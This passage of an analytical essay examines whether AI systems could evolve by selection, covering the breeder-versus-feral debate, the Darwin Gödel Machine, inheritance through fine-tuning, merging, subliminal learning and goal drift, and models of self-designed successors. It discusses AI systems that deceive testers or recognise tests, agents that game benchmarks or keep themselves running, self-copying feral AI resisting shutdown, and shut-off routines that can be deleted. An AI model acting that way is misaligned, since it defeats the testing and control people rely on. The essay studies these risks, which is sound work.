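That answers the idea that deliberate deception could be the origin of selfishness, but selection can also favour concealment without any intention to deceive. Some moths evolved misleading wing patterns this way. If tests remove systems that misbehave openly but miss those that misbehave only in rare situations, the second kind will make up a larger share of the remaining systems, even if none of them has a concept of a test.

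### The concession about feral AI

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call such systems feral, by analogy with animals that escape and breed on their own, and think they would be a grave danger.

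People might even bring about natural selection among AI systems deliberately. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier by walling off millions of robots to fight for control of a factory. The winners program the factory's 3D printers to make their offspring. The army sets up the contest but doesn't decide which robots reproduce.

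AI systems that escaped human control wouldn't necessarily evolve blindly either. An intelligent system could plan its successors, as in Harris's model, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent one would leave its own development to chance. Such planning would protect people only if the plans were good for them. Boudry and Friederich claim only that natural selection wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and they accept that AI could still cause one in other ways.

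In a longer 2026 essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry goes further and finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. One of his readers pointed out that these systems would be more like feral dogs than wolves, which people never bred. Feral dogs descend from tame ones and keep many of their traits, so feral AI systems would also start with whatever docility their developers had bred into them. How long they kept it would depend on how quickly they evolved and whether docility put them at a disadvantage.

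### Many breeders with different aims

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder from ecosystem scenarios in nearly the same way, but they find *The Selfish Machine* too reassuring. In passages that Boudry quotes, they object, among other things, that he and Friederich assume central control over copying. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and hobbyists, customers and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than farming.

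Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds through separate decisions, many of them unconscious, without a central programme. He adds that when people select for many different things, AI systems are less likely to converge on a single type, including a selfish one.

This is right about traits on which people's preferences differ, but not about traits that nearly everyone favors. Suppose a hundred groups of users each select models for a different skill, but all are slightly more likely to keep a model that flatters them. If flattery brings a model 5% more copies in each generation, flattery will spread from 10% of models to half of them in about 45 generations. A crowd also can't change course as easily as a single breeder, who can stop breeding from affected animals after noticing a problem. When one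 user rejects a bad model, everyone else's copies remain in place.

Müller and his co-authors also argue that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, while a platform selects for the time people spend on it or for skill at evading filters, and an adversary selects for the ability to attack. Boudry accepts this but compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, where the harm is real but comes from people pursuing profit. He would restrain the breeders, much as governments regulate tobacco firms. That works only if the breeders can be identified, which becomes less likely as more people can modify and publish models.

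### Selecting for intelligence

The main objection Müller and his co-authors raise to comparing AI systems with domestic animals such as cows is that developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, the same advantage that lets people control other species.

Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. Programmers improved them for decades until they far surpassed any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control than they used to be. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

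Chess programs show that ability in one domain needn't bring a desire for power. They are a weak test of control, though, because they can only choose moves. An agent that can write software and use the internet has far more ways to do something its owner didn't want, even without a desire for dominance. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 hadn't gone through a long period of blind selection. They were hard to contain because they were skilled at hacking and had a task to pursue. A reader of Boudry's next essay cited the incident against him.

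Boudry's figure for the number of generations is also imprecise. In that next essay he writes of millions of rounds of selection instead of thousands, and he calculates neither number. The time required depends heavily on how long each generation lasts. At one generation every three months, a thousand generations would take 250 years. At one a minute, a thousand would take about 17 hours, and even a million would take less than two years.

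### Whether a language model can deceive

Müller and his co-authors think that deception by current AI systems already undermines breeding, because breeders can't select for safety if they can't tell which systems are safe. Boudry considers most of the evidence of deception misleading, because a language model trained on human writing will produce deceptive text where a human character would deceive, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He also argues that deception lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that deceive. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that successive models have scored better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

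Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a moth with misleading wing patterns has no intentions, but that its genes have something like an interest in deceiving birds, because the genes become more common when the deception works. He sees no such feedback for a language model in use, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that developers select parameters, architectures and training methods, not whole systems that have to struggle to survive.

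These two arguments don't fit together well. If companies retrain models when they discover deception, then a model's chances of remaining in use do depend on whether people discover its deception. Retraining removes the deception that testers find and leaves the rest. Test scores would improve if models had become more honest, but also if they had become better at recognising tests. Boudry is right that none of this shows deception increasing over generations of models, and Müller and his co-authors haven't supplied evidence that it is.

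He also thinks people confuse two meanings of "goal". Evolved animals have persistent drives tied to a sense of self, whereas a program has a narrow target that someone gave it. A language model alone does nothing until someone prompts it, but an agent's surrounding program can run the model repeatedly for hours or days. One reader replied that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period is growing quickly. Such an agent still has no drive of its own to survive, but it may keep itself running if that helps it finish its task.

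### The reply of July 2026

Boudry condensed the longer essay into a letter to the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, *Domesticated, not feral*. In it, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said the assessment overstated how near it is. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July 2026.

They stand by their argument that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because testing of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic". An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, as opposed to its genes. Testers can observe what a system does, but they can't yet tell from its weights everything it might do, so they may miss a rare and catastrophic failure. Müller and colleagues add that there is a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it.

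The size of the problem depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of a million. A company that tests it in 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public then has ten million conversations with it every day, the harmful behaviour will appear about ten times a day. Companies can improve their chances of finding it by testing the situations most likely to cause it, but only if they can guess what those are.

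Boudry grants that testing is phenotypic and that this carries some risk. He replies that all breeding was phenotypic until genetic engineering and embryo selection, and that dog breeders did well without understanding genes. But a breeder who misjudges a puppy has only one bad dog, while a company that misjudges a model may install the same fault on millions of machines in a week.

Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to environmental damage. It holds that people shouldn't postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is uncertain. Müller and colleagues want to go further. They think the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst that experts consider possible, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society.

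Boudry objects that caution can also cause harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and opposition to genetically modified Golden Rice for blindness caused by a lack of vitamin A. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, as does Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle. The Rio wording partly meets Boudry's objection because it calls for cost-effective measures, which excludes those that do more harm than good. His objection is stronger against planning for the worst case, which would ignore the benefits of AI however unlikely the catastrophe.

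Müller and his co-authors support their call for urgency by noting that Hendrycks, an AI safety expert, shares their intuition. This support is weaker than it appears, because they cite his paper for part of their argument. Boudry thinks that predicting how AI will behave also requires knowing what goals and interests are, which psychologists and biologists study and machine-learning experts may not know. This objection has little force against Müller's group, since two of its three members are biologists.

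The two sides also disagree about a comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic. In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas people have domesticated AI for as long as it has existed. Müller and colleagues say he misunderstood them. They meant that before the pandemic, people already knew how new diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to foresee which feral AI systems would cause trouble. Both sides agree that this uncertainty is a reason to prevent ferality in general instead of trying to predict its forms, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves.

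### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that produces AI agents for writing software, makes the disagreement more concrete. Sakana AI created it with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the name refers to an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His Gödel Machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. *Darwin Godel Machine* explains that the newer system instead tries changes out and looks for those that work.

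It begins with one agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A language model writes one change to the parent's code. Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick* quotes the instruction, which asks for a "new, interesting" version of the agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
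4. If the new agent works and adds something of interest, it can join the archive and become a parent in a later round.

The variants differ in their surrounding program, and each one inherits its parent's code apart from the latest change. The archive keeps older agents, so a bad change doesn't end the search because a later round can start again from an ancestor. This is cumulative selection, except that the changes come from a language model rather than random mutation.

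Müller and his co-authors see the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. The search is open-ended, so nobody specifies in advance what a better agent should look like. The agents also work on code, and their own code changes from one generation to the next. An improvement in programming can therefore make the next improvement easier to find, unlike an increase in milk yield in cattle breeding.

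Boudry calls the Darwin Gödel Machine's process breeding. Researchers chose the tests: SWE-bench, a collection of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. An agent's results on them largely determine whether it has offspring, and no agent reproduces outside the experiment. Boudry borrows a comparison from the chatbot Claude, which likened the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs, to a dish of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic.

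The line between breeding and natural selection is hard to draw because people can control what selection favours without controlling whether copying continues, or the reverse. A person put the antibiotic in the dish, but nobody wanted resistant bacteria or picked out the survivors. The programs in Tierra copied themselves and had no tests to pass, but Ray could have ended the experiment at any moment.

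| | People can stop the copying | People can't stop the copying |
|---|---|---|
| **People choose what selection favours** | The Darwin Gödel Machine | A published model that many users copy and modify for their own purposes |
| **Selection favours whatever spreads** | Tierra | Feral AI |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a case of breeding on both counts, so Boudry describes its present state correctly. Published models are harder to classify because individual users choose which versions to copy, but neither they nor the original developer can recall the copies that others hold. Boudry emphasises the users' choices, while Müller and his co-authors emphasise the loss of control.

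Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people control the test but not everything it rewards. An agent that found a way to pass without properly fixing the bug would be as likely to have offspring as one that fixed it properly and got the same score. The researchers could correct this once they noticed it, as a breeder could stop breeding from a sick dog.

Rana and Singh consider the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply until regulators can measure when a system has crossed from one to the other. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has four of the five properties on their list. It starts new agents automatically, their changes persist, a language model supplies new variants, and some variants do better than others. The agents lack the fifth property, a way to act on the outside world. Internet access would give them that, but they would also need to obtain their own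 computers to reproduce without passing the researchers' tests.

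## Where heritable variation would come from

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine differ because a language model rewrites their code. People and AI systems also change models on purpose, train one model on another's output, and add to the notes and instructions an agent works from, so new variants can arise even though exact copying rules out accidental ones. Selection can build on these differences only if later systems inherit them and keep them long enough for them to spread.

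How long a trait must last to spread depends on the advantage it gives. If a fraction m of copies fail to inherit a rare trait, it spreads only if its bearers leave more than 1/(1 − m) times as many copies as other systems do. If half of the copies lose it, systems with the trait must leave more than twice as many. The arithmetic is the same as for the corner-cutting system that risked detection.

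### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models keep many of their parents' traits, but how many depends on what each developer changes. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied this descent in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, using the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one family, an IBM model had 18 children, only two of which had children of their own. The family grew to 147 models over five generations.

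The researchers used each model's metadata, a short record that lists details such as its licence, languages and task, as a stand-in for DNA. They measured how much of this text pairs of models shared. Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random, as inheritance would produce. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

Random changes would instead make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. If each child changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would share 90% with its parent but only about 81% with a sibling, because the two would mostly have changed different traits. Laufer and colleagues therefore conclude that changes are frequent and that different developers tend to make the same ones.

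A child model's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 cases, and its task differed in 23%. If those rates held in every generation and no change ever reversed, half of all lineages would lose their original licence in about four generations and their original task in fewer than three. By the rule above, a licence would need to bring a model about 18% more descendants to avoid becoming rarer. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that companies evolve because they stop resembling their ancestors after a few generations, and for these traits his objection applies to models too.

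Most recorded lineages are also short. Some models are nearly 40 generations below their base model, but the study's counts of family structures imply that only about 21% of models with a fine-tuning parent also have a recorded grandparent, and about 6% have a great-grandparent. Cumulative selection can have some effect over 40 generations but very little over three.

The changes had clear directions. Licences became more permissive, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent model's terms. Descendants of multilingual models listed only English or a few languages. A child model's documentation was about half as long as its parent's. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits explain these trends.

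A trait can become more common without selection. If everyone who fine-tunes a multilingual model trains it on English conversations, all its children will be English models, and English will become more common even if English models have no more descendants than others. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the second term, which covers imperfect inheritance. To demonstrate selection, researchers would also have to show that models with a given trait have more descendants because of it.

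Metadata is also a poor guide to behaviour. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, and two models with the same metadata may answer the same question differently. Some relationships between models were never recorded, and changes to Hugging Face's forms may have made some models look more alike than they are. The study is good evidence that people produce many varied descendants from published models, but it doesn't show whether a tendency to deceive, for example, would persist through repeated fine-tuning.

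### Merging

A merged model inherits from two or more parents. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction. Freitas and Merkle wanted designers to rule out sexual reproduction in self-copying machines because it creates new combinations. One model might contribute programming skill and another medical skill, and selection could then favour a combination that neither lineage had produced alone. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent on Hugging Face, and Laufer and colleagues left them out of their comparison of relatives.

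How long a difference lasts depends on how people merge the models. The simplest method averages the parents' weights, so a weight of 2 in one parent and 4 in the other becomes 3 in the child. If a whole population reproduced by averaging random pairs, the variance of each weight would halve each generation and fall below a thousandth of its original value after ten. Darwin's critics raised the same problem when many people thought that parents' traits blended in their offspring. Genes avoid this problem because they are inherited whole, and a merging method that takes complete layers from one parent or the other avoids much of it too. As long as merges remain rare, even averaging won't remove much of the variation among published models.

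### Traits carried by training data

A model can also inherit a trait from another model without receiving its weights. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model picked up a preference for owls by training on numbers that an owl-preferring model had generated. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

In a typical experiment, the researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, say cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then train a "student", another copy of the original model, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before, although the new training data never mentioned cats.

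The teacher and student usually have to be closely related. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect disappears when they come from different original models, though a later study passed traits between models of different designs by using ordinary language instead of numbers. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), follow-up studies found that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student.

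However, the effect may depend on a particular training method. Many researchers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter. The adapter's rank determines how many numbers it contains. For a square block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the block.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank of the LoRA adapters used to train student models. They trained the students on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all of a student's weights instead of an adapter, they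 found no transmission of the preference.

The system prompt, a text that the model receives before each conversation, mattered as well. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers had the same prompt in training and in the test. When the researchers left the prompt out of the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an unstable way of transmitting behaviour. But a different prompt could also strengthen the effect. Students that had a prompt describing the model as ChatGPT throughout mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time. The original experiments also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

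One round of training doesn't show whether a trait would last long enough to matter for selection. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the chain to ten generations:

1. They fine-tuned a small open model on 90 examples in which it named the owl.
2. This teacher answered 30,000 requests to continue a sequence of numbers, and the researchers kept only answers without words.
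3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers.
4. The new model produced numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on to the tenth generation.

They did this with three teachers. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the teachers mentioned them every time. The teachers' students mentioned owls 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation did so 21.1% of the time. After the large loss at the first step, the rate fell by about 10% per generation on average. If we treat this as the share of copies that lose the trait, a reproductive advantage of about 11% would be enough to maintain it.

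These lineages weren't typical, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for the unusually large share of their answers that passed the filter. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly everything it wrote and the students had little to learn from. This is a small example of a difference in fitness, because a teacher that can't produce usable training data has little influence on later models. But a love of owls gave no lineage an advantage, so the experiment measures inheritance without selection.

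The inherited trait could also be present without showing in a student's answers. Vo and colleagues found that, without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as their teachers' had. When the researchers added one student's internal difference to the original model, it began to mention owls even without the prompt. A developer who tested only the students' answers without the prompt would wrongly conclude that the trait had gone.

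Vo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Roe and colleagues with ordinary text. Each of seven traits faded or held steady over repeated rounds, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. Training data can therefore carry a trait for several generations, but far less reliably than a copied file does.

### Stored memory and instructions

Researchers call it goal drift when an agent moves away from the goal in its instructions during a long task, even though its weights stay the same. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which agents had one goal, such as reducing emissions, while other material pushed them towards a competing one, such as making a profit. All the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more if they had first spent a long time pursuing an intermediate goal. Telling an agent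 more firmly to keep to its assigned goal reduced the drift substantially.

Goal drift normally ends with the task. It becomes heritable if another agent takes over the record of what the first one did. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the newer models tested resisted direct pressure to abandon their goals. But when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction.

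The weaker agent's mistake continued in a model with entirely different weights. A company that replaced its agent with a better one but kept the old agent's working notes could carry over mistakes in the same way. A single handover doesn't show how long the drift would last, though, and a better agent might correct it at the second or third.

Computers can copy notes and instructions as exactly as weights, so a useful set of instructions can last indefinitely if people keep reusing the file. Memory changes faster when agents summarise it to save space. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping any given note, about half of the original notes will be gone after 14 handovers. An operator can also erase everything by starting the next agent with an empty memory, which is much easier than finding and removing an unwanted tendency in the weights.

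### Successors that AI systems design

An AI system that designs its successor could change the weights, the surrounding program and the instructions together. The successor might then have little in common with its parent, so it isn't clear that the parent's success would help predict the successor's. Harris built his mathematical model for this case.

He replaces the biologist's picture of small, reversible mutations with a tree. The first program is the root, and each branch leads to a successor it might design. Programs never return to an earlier point on the tree, and the number of possible branches has no limit. Even if every program had to fit into one terabyte, the number of possible programs would have more than two trillion digits, and nearly all of those programs would crash or do nothing.

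In each generation, the population changes according to

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, and fₘ is its fitness, the factor by which it multiplies through the computing power people give its successors. Qₙₘ is the probability that a successor designed by m is program n. The sum is over all possible parents. In this model, people control f but not Q, because they can decide which successors to run but not which ones a program proposes.

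A program's present fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success in this model. Suppose program A triples in number in the first generation, but designs successors that grow by a factor of only 1.5 per generation. Program B grows by a factor of 1.5 at first, but its successors double each generation. After four generations, one copy of A has about 10 descendants and one copy of B has 12, and B's lead keeps growing in every later generation.

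Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which all of a program's descendants together multiply per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is their number after s generations, the exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. It is 1.5 for A and 2 for B. (If growth keeps alternating between ever-longer fast and slow periods, there may be no single value, and Harris then uses an upper and a lower one.)

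The exponent can fall from parent to child but can't rise, because a parent's descendants include all of its child's. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and its two possible successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The next step raises or lowers fitness by 0.25, the one after that by 0.125, and so on. A lineage that goes up every time approaches a fitness of 2. One that goes down at the first step can't exceed 1, however well its later members design their successors, so its share of the population shrinks towards zero.

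Average fitness needn't rise. If every program designs only one kind of successor, each slightly worse than the last, selection has no competing variants to act on, and fitness can fall towards zero. In the Price equation, the loss from bad design outweighs any gain from selection.

A capable AI system might design successors worse than itself. Harris acknowledges that this may seem odd but points out that a temporary loss might be a necessary step towards a better design. The system could also make mistakes, especially if its successors were too complex for it to predict. Self-redesign therefore supplies plenty of variation without ensuring that good designs last.

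### How exact copying can help selection

Exact copies can preserve a good design while other systems vary. Harris models this with a condition he calls η-locking, under which every program has at least a fixed probability η, greater than zero, of producing a locked copy of itself. That copy then produces only further locked copies with the same fitness. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit.

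To see why, suppose the limit is 2.0 and η is 10%. Consider all the locked lines with a fitness above 1.9:

- These lines keep all their descendants, so they grow by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation.
- Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't grow faster than 1.9.
- Unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9 turn at least a tenth of their successors into locked copies, so the unlocked part grows by at most 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8.

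The high-fitness locked lines therefore outgrow everything else. The same argument works for 1.99 or any other value below 2.0, so the average must approach 2.0.

The takeover can be fairly quick even if locked copies are rare at first. Suppose a locked line makes up 1% of the population and grows by a factor of 2.0 per generation, while the rest grows by a factor of 1.8. The ratio of locked to other programs starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 2.0/1.8, or about 1.11, each generation. The locked line overtakes the rest after about 44 generations. If it started as one program in a million, it would need about 131. The takeover would be faster in Harris's model, because other programs would also keep adding new locked copies.

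Some of the experimenters may do as well as the locked line, or better, but as a group they fall behind because their failures lower their average, while the locked line has no failures. A weaker condition, which Harris calls η-preservation, requires only that each program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor no worse than itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can still rise and fall forever, because a good successor may itself produce mostly bad successors.

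Exact copying helps selection when some systems keep producing new designs, because it preserves the best ones. A company gets some of this benefit when it keeps an old model in service while trying out a new one, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine by keeping its earlier agents. Preventing evolution would require controlling redesign as well as checking the hash of every copy.

The theorem doesn't specify how long convergence takes. The limit is only the best that the first program's descendants can reach, which may be well below the best possible design. If fitness has no upper bound, a new design can be so successful that it outnumbers all the earlier locked lines, even though most of its successors are failures. Unfit programs can then repeatedly make up a large share of the population. High fitness also isn't necessarily good for people, since a system may gain computing power by deceiving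 those who allocate it.

### How quickly learning and design could work

A locked line does badly if conditions change, because it can't adapt. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population might catch up after such a change.

In one model, each individual chooses between two actions in every generation. Only one action succeeds, the same one for everyone, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage whose members always chose the action more likely to succeed would die out the first time it failed. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the fraction of its members that choose each action equals that action's chance of success.

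If the first action succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of a lineage chooses it, the lineage loses

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

of logarithmic growth per generation compared with the best possible behaviour. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret. In their main example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage that still behaves as if p were 0.4 has a regret of 0.081, so it grows about 8% less per generation than a perfectly adapted lineage. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour.

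The population can then adapt in three ways:

- **Darwinian:** behaviours stay fixed, and the adapted minority slowly replaces the rest.
- **Lamarckian:** the others also learn. In each generation they close 10% of the gap between their behaviour and the best one, and their offspring inherit the improvement.
- **Agent-directed:** before learning, they also try out a variant that closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it. With several variants, an evaluator keeps the best.

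Lo and Zhao simulated each process 200,000 times. The table gives the average number of generations before regret fell to a given share of its starting value, with one variant per generation in the agent-directed case.

| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the adapted minority starts so small. That minority needs about 114 generations to grow to half of the population, and if no member had the right behaviour at the start, the population would never adapt. Learning removes this delay. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to 1% when the gap shrinks to a tenth, which takes 22 generations if each closes 10% of the remaining gap. Each extra variant per generation helps less than the last. Having ten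 instead of one cuts the time to reach 1% from 6.2 generations to 3.9, because no variant can close more than half of the gap.

In this example, learning beats natural selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. When it closes only 1%, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reach 1% of the initial regret, far more than the Darwinian population takes. Slow learning delays adaptation here because it makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection between them.

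The comparison is also in generations, which may take much longer in one process than in the other. If a Darwinian generation is a ten-minute file transfer, 145 generations take about a day. If an agent-directed generation requires a week of training and testing, 6.2 generations take about six weeks. The Darwinian process could therefore be faster in real systems, particularly if a suitable variant already exists and only needs to be copied.

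Much of the speed comes from an optimistic assumption about how variants are designed. In the main model, every variant moves towards the best behaviour, and only the distance is uncertain. Harris allows successors to be worse than their parents, so he needs locked copies to guarantee progress. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, in which case faster search reaches the wrong behaviour sooner.

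They also leave out mutation and keep the quality of learning and search the same in every generation, so a system in their model never gets better at improving itself. That possibility is a large part of why people worry about AI systems that design their successors. Harris's programs can differ in how well they design, but they can't adjust their designs to what rival systems or people do. He also excludes communication and alliances between systems.

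Developers exchange parts between lineages when they merge AI models or reuse code, but neither of these two models allows this. If rivals could adopt a useful trait, it could spread without its original lineage having more descendants. Neither model takes its growth rates from measurements of AI systems, so the 44 generations in the locking example and the 6.2 in Lo and Zhao's simulation illustrate the processes but don't predict how fast real systems will change.

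## Whether one round of selection is enough to do harm

A population that fails Yudkowsky's conditions for complex adaptation may still become dangerous, because making one harmful variant common takes much less selection than evolving something as complex as an eye. An initial filter and exact copying prevent this only if no harmful variant passes the filter and nobody creates one later.

### A replicator with a broken brake

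In an early comment under *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a reader argued that one round of selection is enough to do harm. The reader agreed that the conditions might be necessary for complex structures, but imagined nanodevices that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation disables that circuit in one device, its offspring inherit the fault and never stop copying. This takes only one round of selection because the mutant loses a part and doesn't need any new ability.

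Suppose a million devices have reached their limit and stopped replicating, except for one mutant whose line still doubles every 1,000 seconds, the rate in Yudkowsky's example. After 20 doublings, or about five and a half hours, the mutant's descendants outnumber all the other devices.

The encryption that Yudkowsky recommended, which makes a flipped bit fatal to the device, would prevent most such accidents. Another reader asked whether a quick checksum would work as well. Someone answered that a device might keep working if its checking routine was damaged, but couldn't read its own instructions if its decryption routine was damaged. Like the checksum, the separate shut-off circuit is less reliable than encryption because the device could still copy itself without it.

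Biologists have a similar problem with bacteria engineered to carry a kill switch, a set of added genes that kills the cell in response to a signal. According to *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes*, kill switches harm cells even when they are off, because the cells still make a little of the toxic product. Cells that lose the switch therefore grow faster and eventually take over.

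*Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* (Rottinghaus, Ferreiro et al., 2022) describes how much work it took to make a kill switch last. In the strain of *E. coli* it reports on, a particular chemical makes the cell produce Cas9, an enzyme that cuts the cell's own DNA. The best of the early versions left between one cell in 10,000 and one in 100,000 alive, and most of the survivors examined had mutations affecting the production of Cas9. Putting four copies of the Cas9 gene into the genome reduced the number of survivors tenfold, but the failures then occurred in the molecules that guide Cas9 to its target. With a second guide and some tuning, fewer than one cell in 400 million survived.

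This worked only while an antibiotic forced the cells to keep the small ring of DNA that carried the guides. Without the antibiotic, cells lost the ring and the switch stopped working in them. The researchers moved a gene that the cells couldn't live without onto the same ring, so that any cell that lost the ring would die. With further adjustments, the switch still killed cells efficiently after 224 generations.

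A shut-off routine is less likely to be lost in software than in bacteria. It uses almost no resources while idle, so variants without it spread no faster until it would have stopped them. Hash checks also make accidental loss very unlikely. But someone who has the files can delete the routine on purpose, which takes much less skill than adding a new ability.

### Colonists at the frontier

The reader's other example was a type of space colonist that starts out very rare but eventually dominates the edge of settlement. It comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson asked which strategies would prevail as colonists spread from star to star.

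In Hanson's model, each colony grows for a while and then launches ships, which he calls seeds, towards more distant stars. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. If no other colonists can overtake the ones at the frontier, the frontier colonists must be using the strategy that makes

x / T as large as possible, provided that G ≥ 1

where x is the distance a seed travels, T is the time between the founding of one colony and the founding of the next, and G is the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to reach the next stop.

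If G were 3, a colony could launch its seeds sooner, when it had the resources for fewer of them, and still leave more than one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead and form a new frontier. This can continue until G falls to 1. If a frontier colony then launches a million seeds, on average only one survives. Colonists who would rather stay and build a lasting civilisation fall behind. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

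Hanson assumes that technology doesn't change, so selection doesn't have to produce any new designs. Colonists only need to have or develop different values, and to have enough time and independence for the fastest to get ahead. Once the fastest lead everywhere, they take most of the territory, because they reach every new star first. If they lead everywhere when the settled region is 1,000 light years across, they will hold seven-eighths of it by the time it is 2,000 light years across.

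An AI system spreading through computers with an unpatched security flaw might be in a similar position if it could patch each computer it took over to keep later arrivals out. But most computers have owners who can take them back, which has no equivalent in Hanson's model. In a later essay on a "rapacious hardscrapple frontier", Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

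The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations, which gives selection time to work. Colonists who travel very long distances go through few generations, and competition might lead them to different strategies from those of Hanson's colonists.

### From one in a million to half

The replicator equation gives the time that a rare variant needs. If it starts with a share x and grows by a factor of 1 + s relative to the rest in each generation, the number of generations it takes to reach half of the population is

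ln((1 − x)/x) / ln(1 + s)

For a variant that starts as one in a million, the top of this fraction is about 13.8. With a 10% advantage (s = 0.1), the variant needs about 145 generations. If it doubles relative to the rest each generation (s = 1), it needs about 20, like the nanodevice with the broken circuit.

Rarity gives little protection because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. Making the variant ten times as rare adds about 24 generations if it has a 10% advantage, and just over three if it has a 100% advantage.

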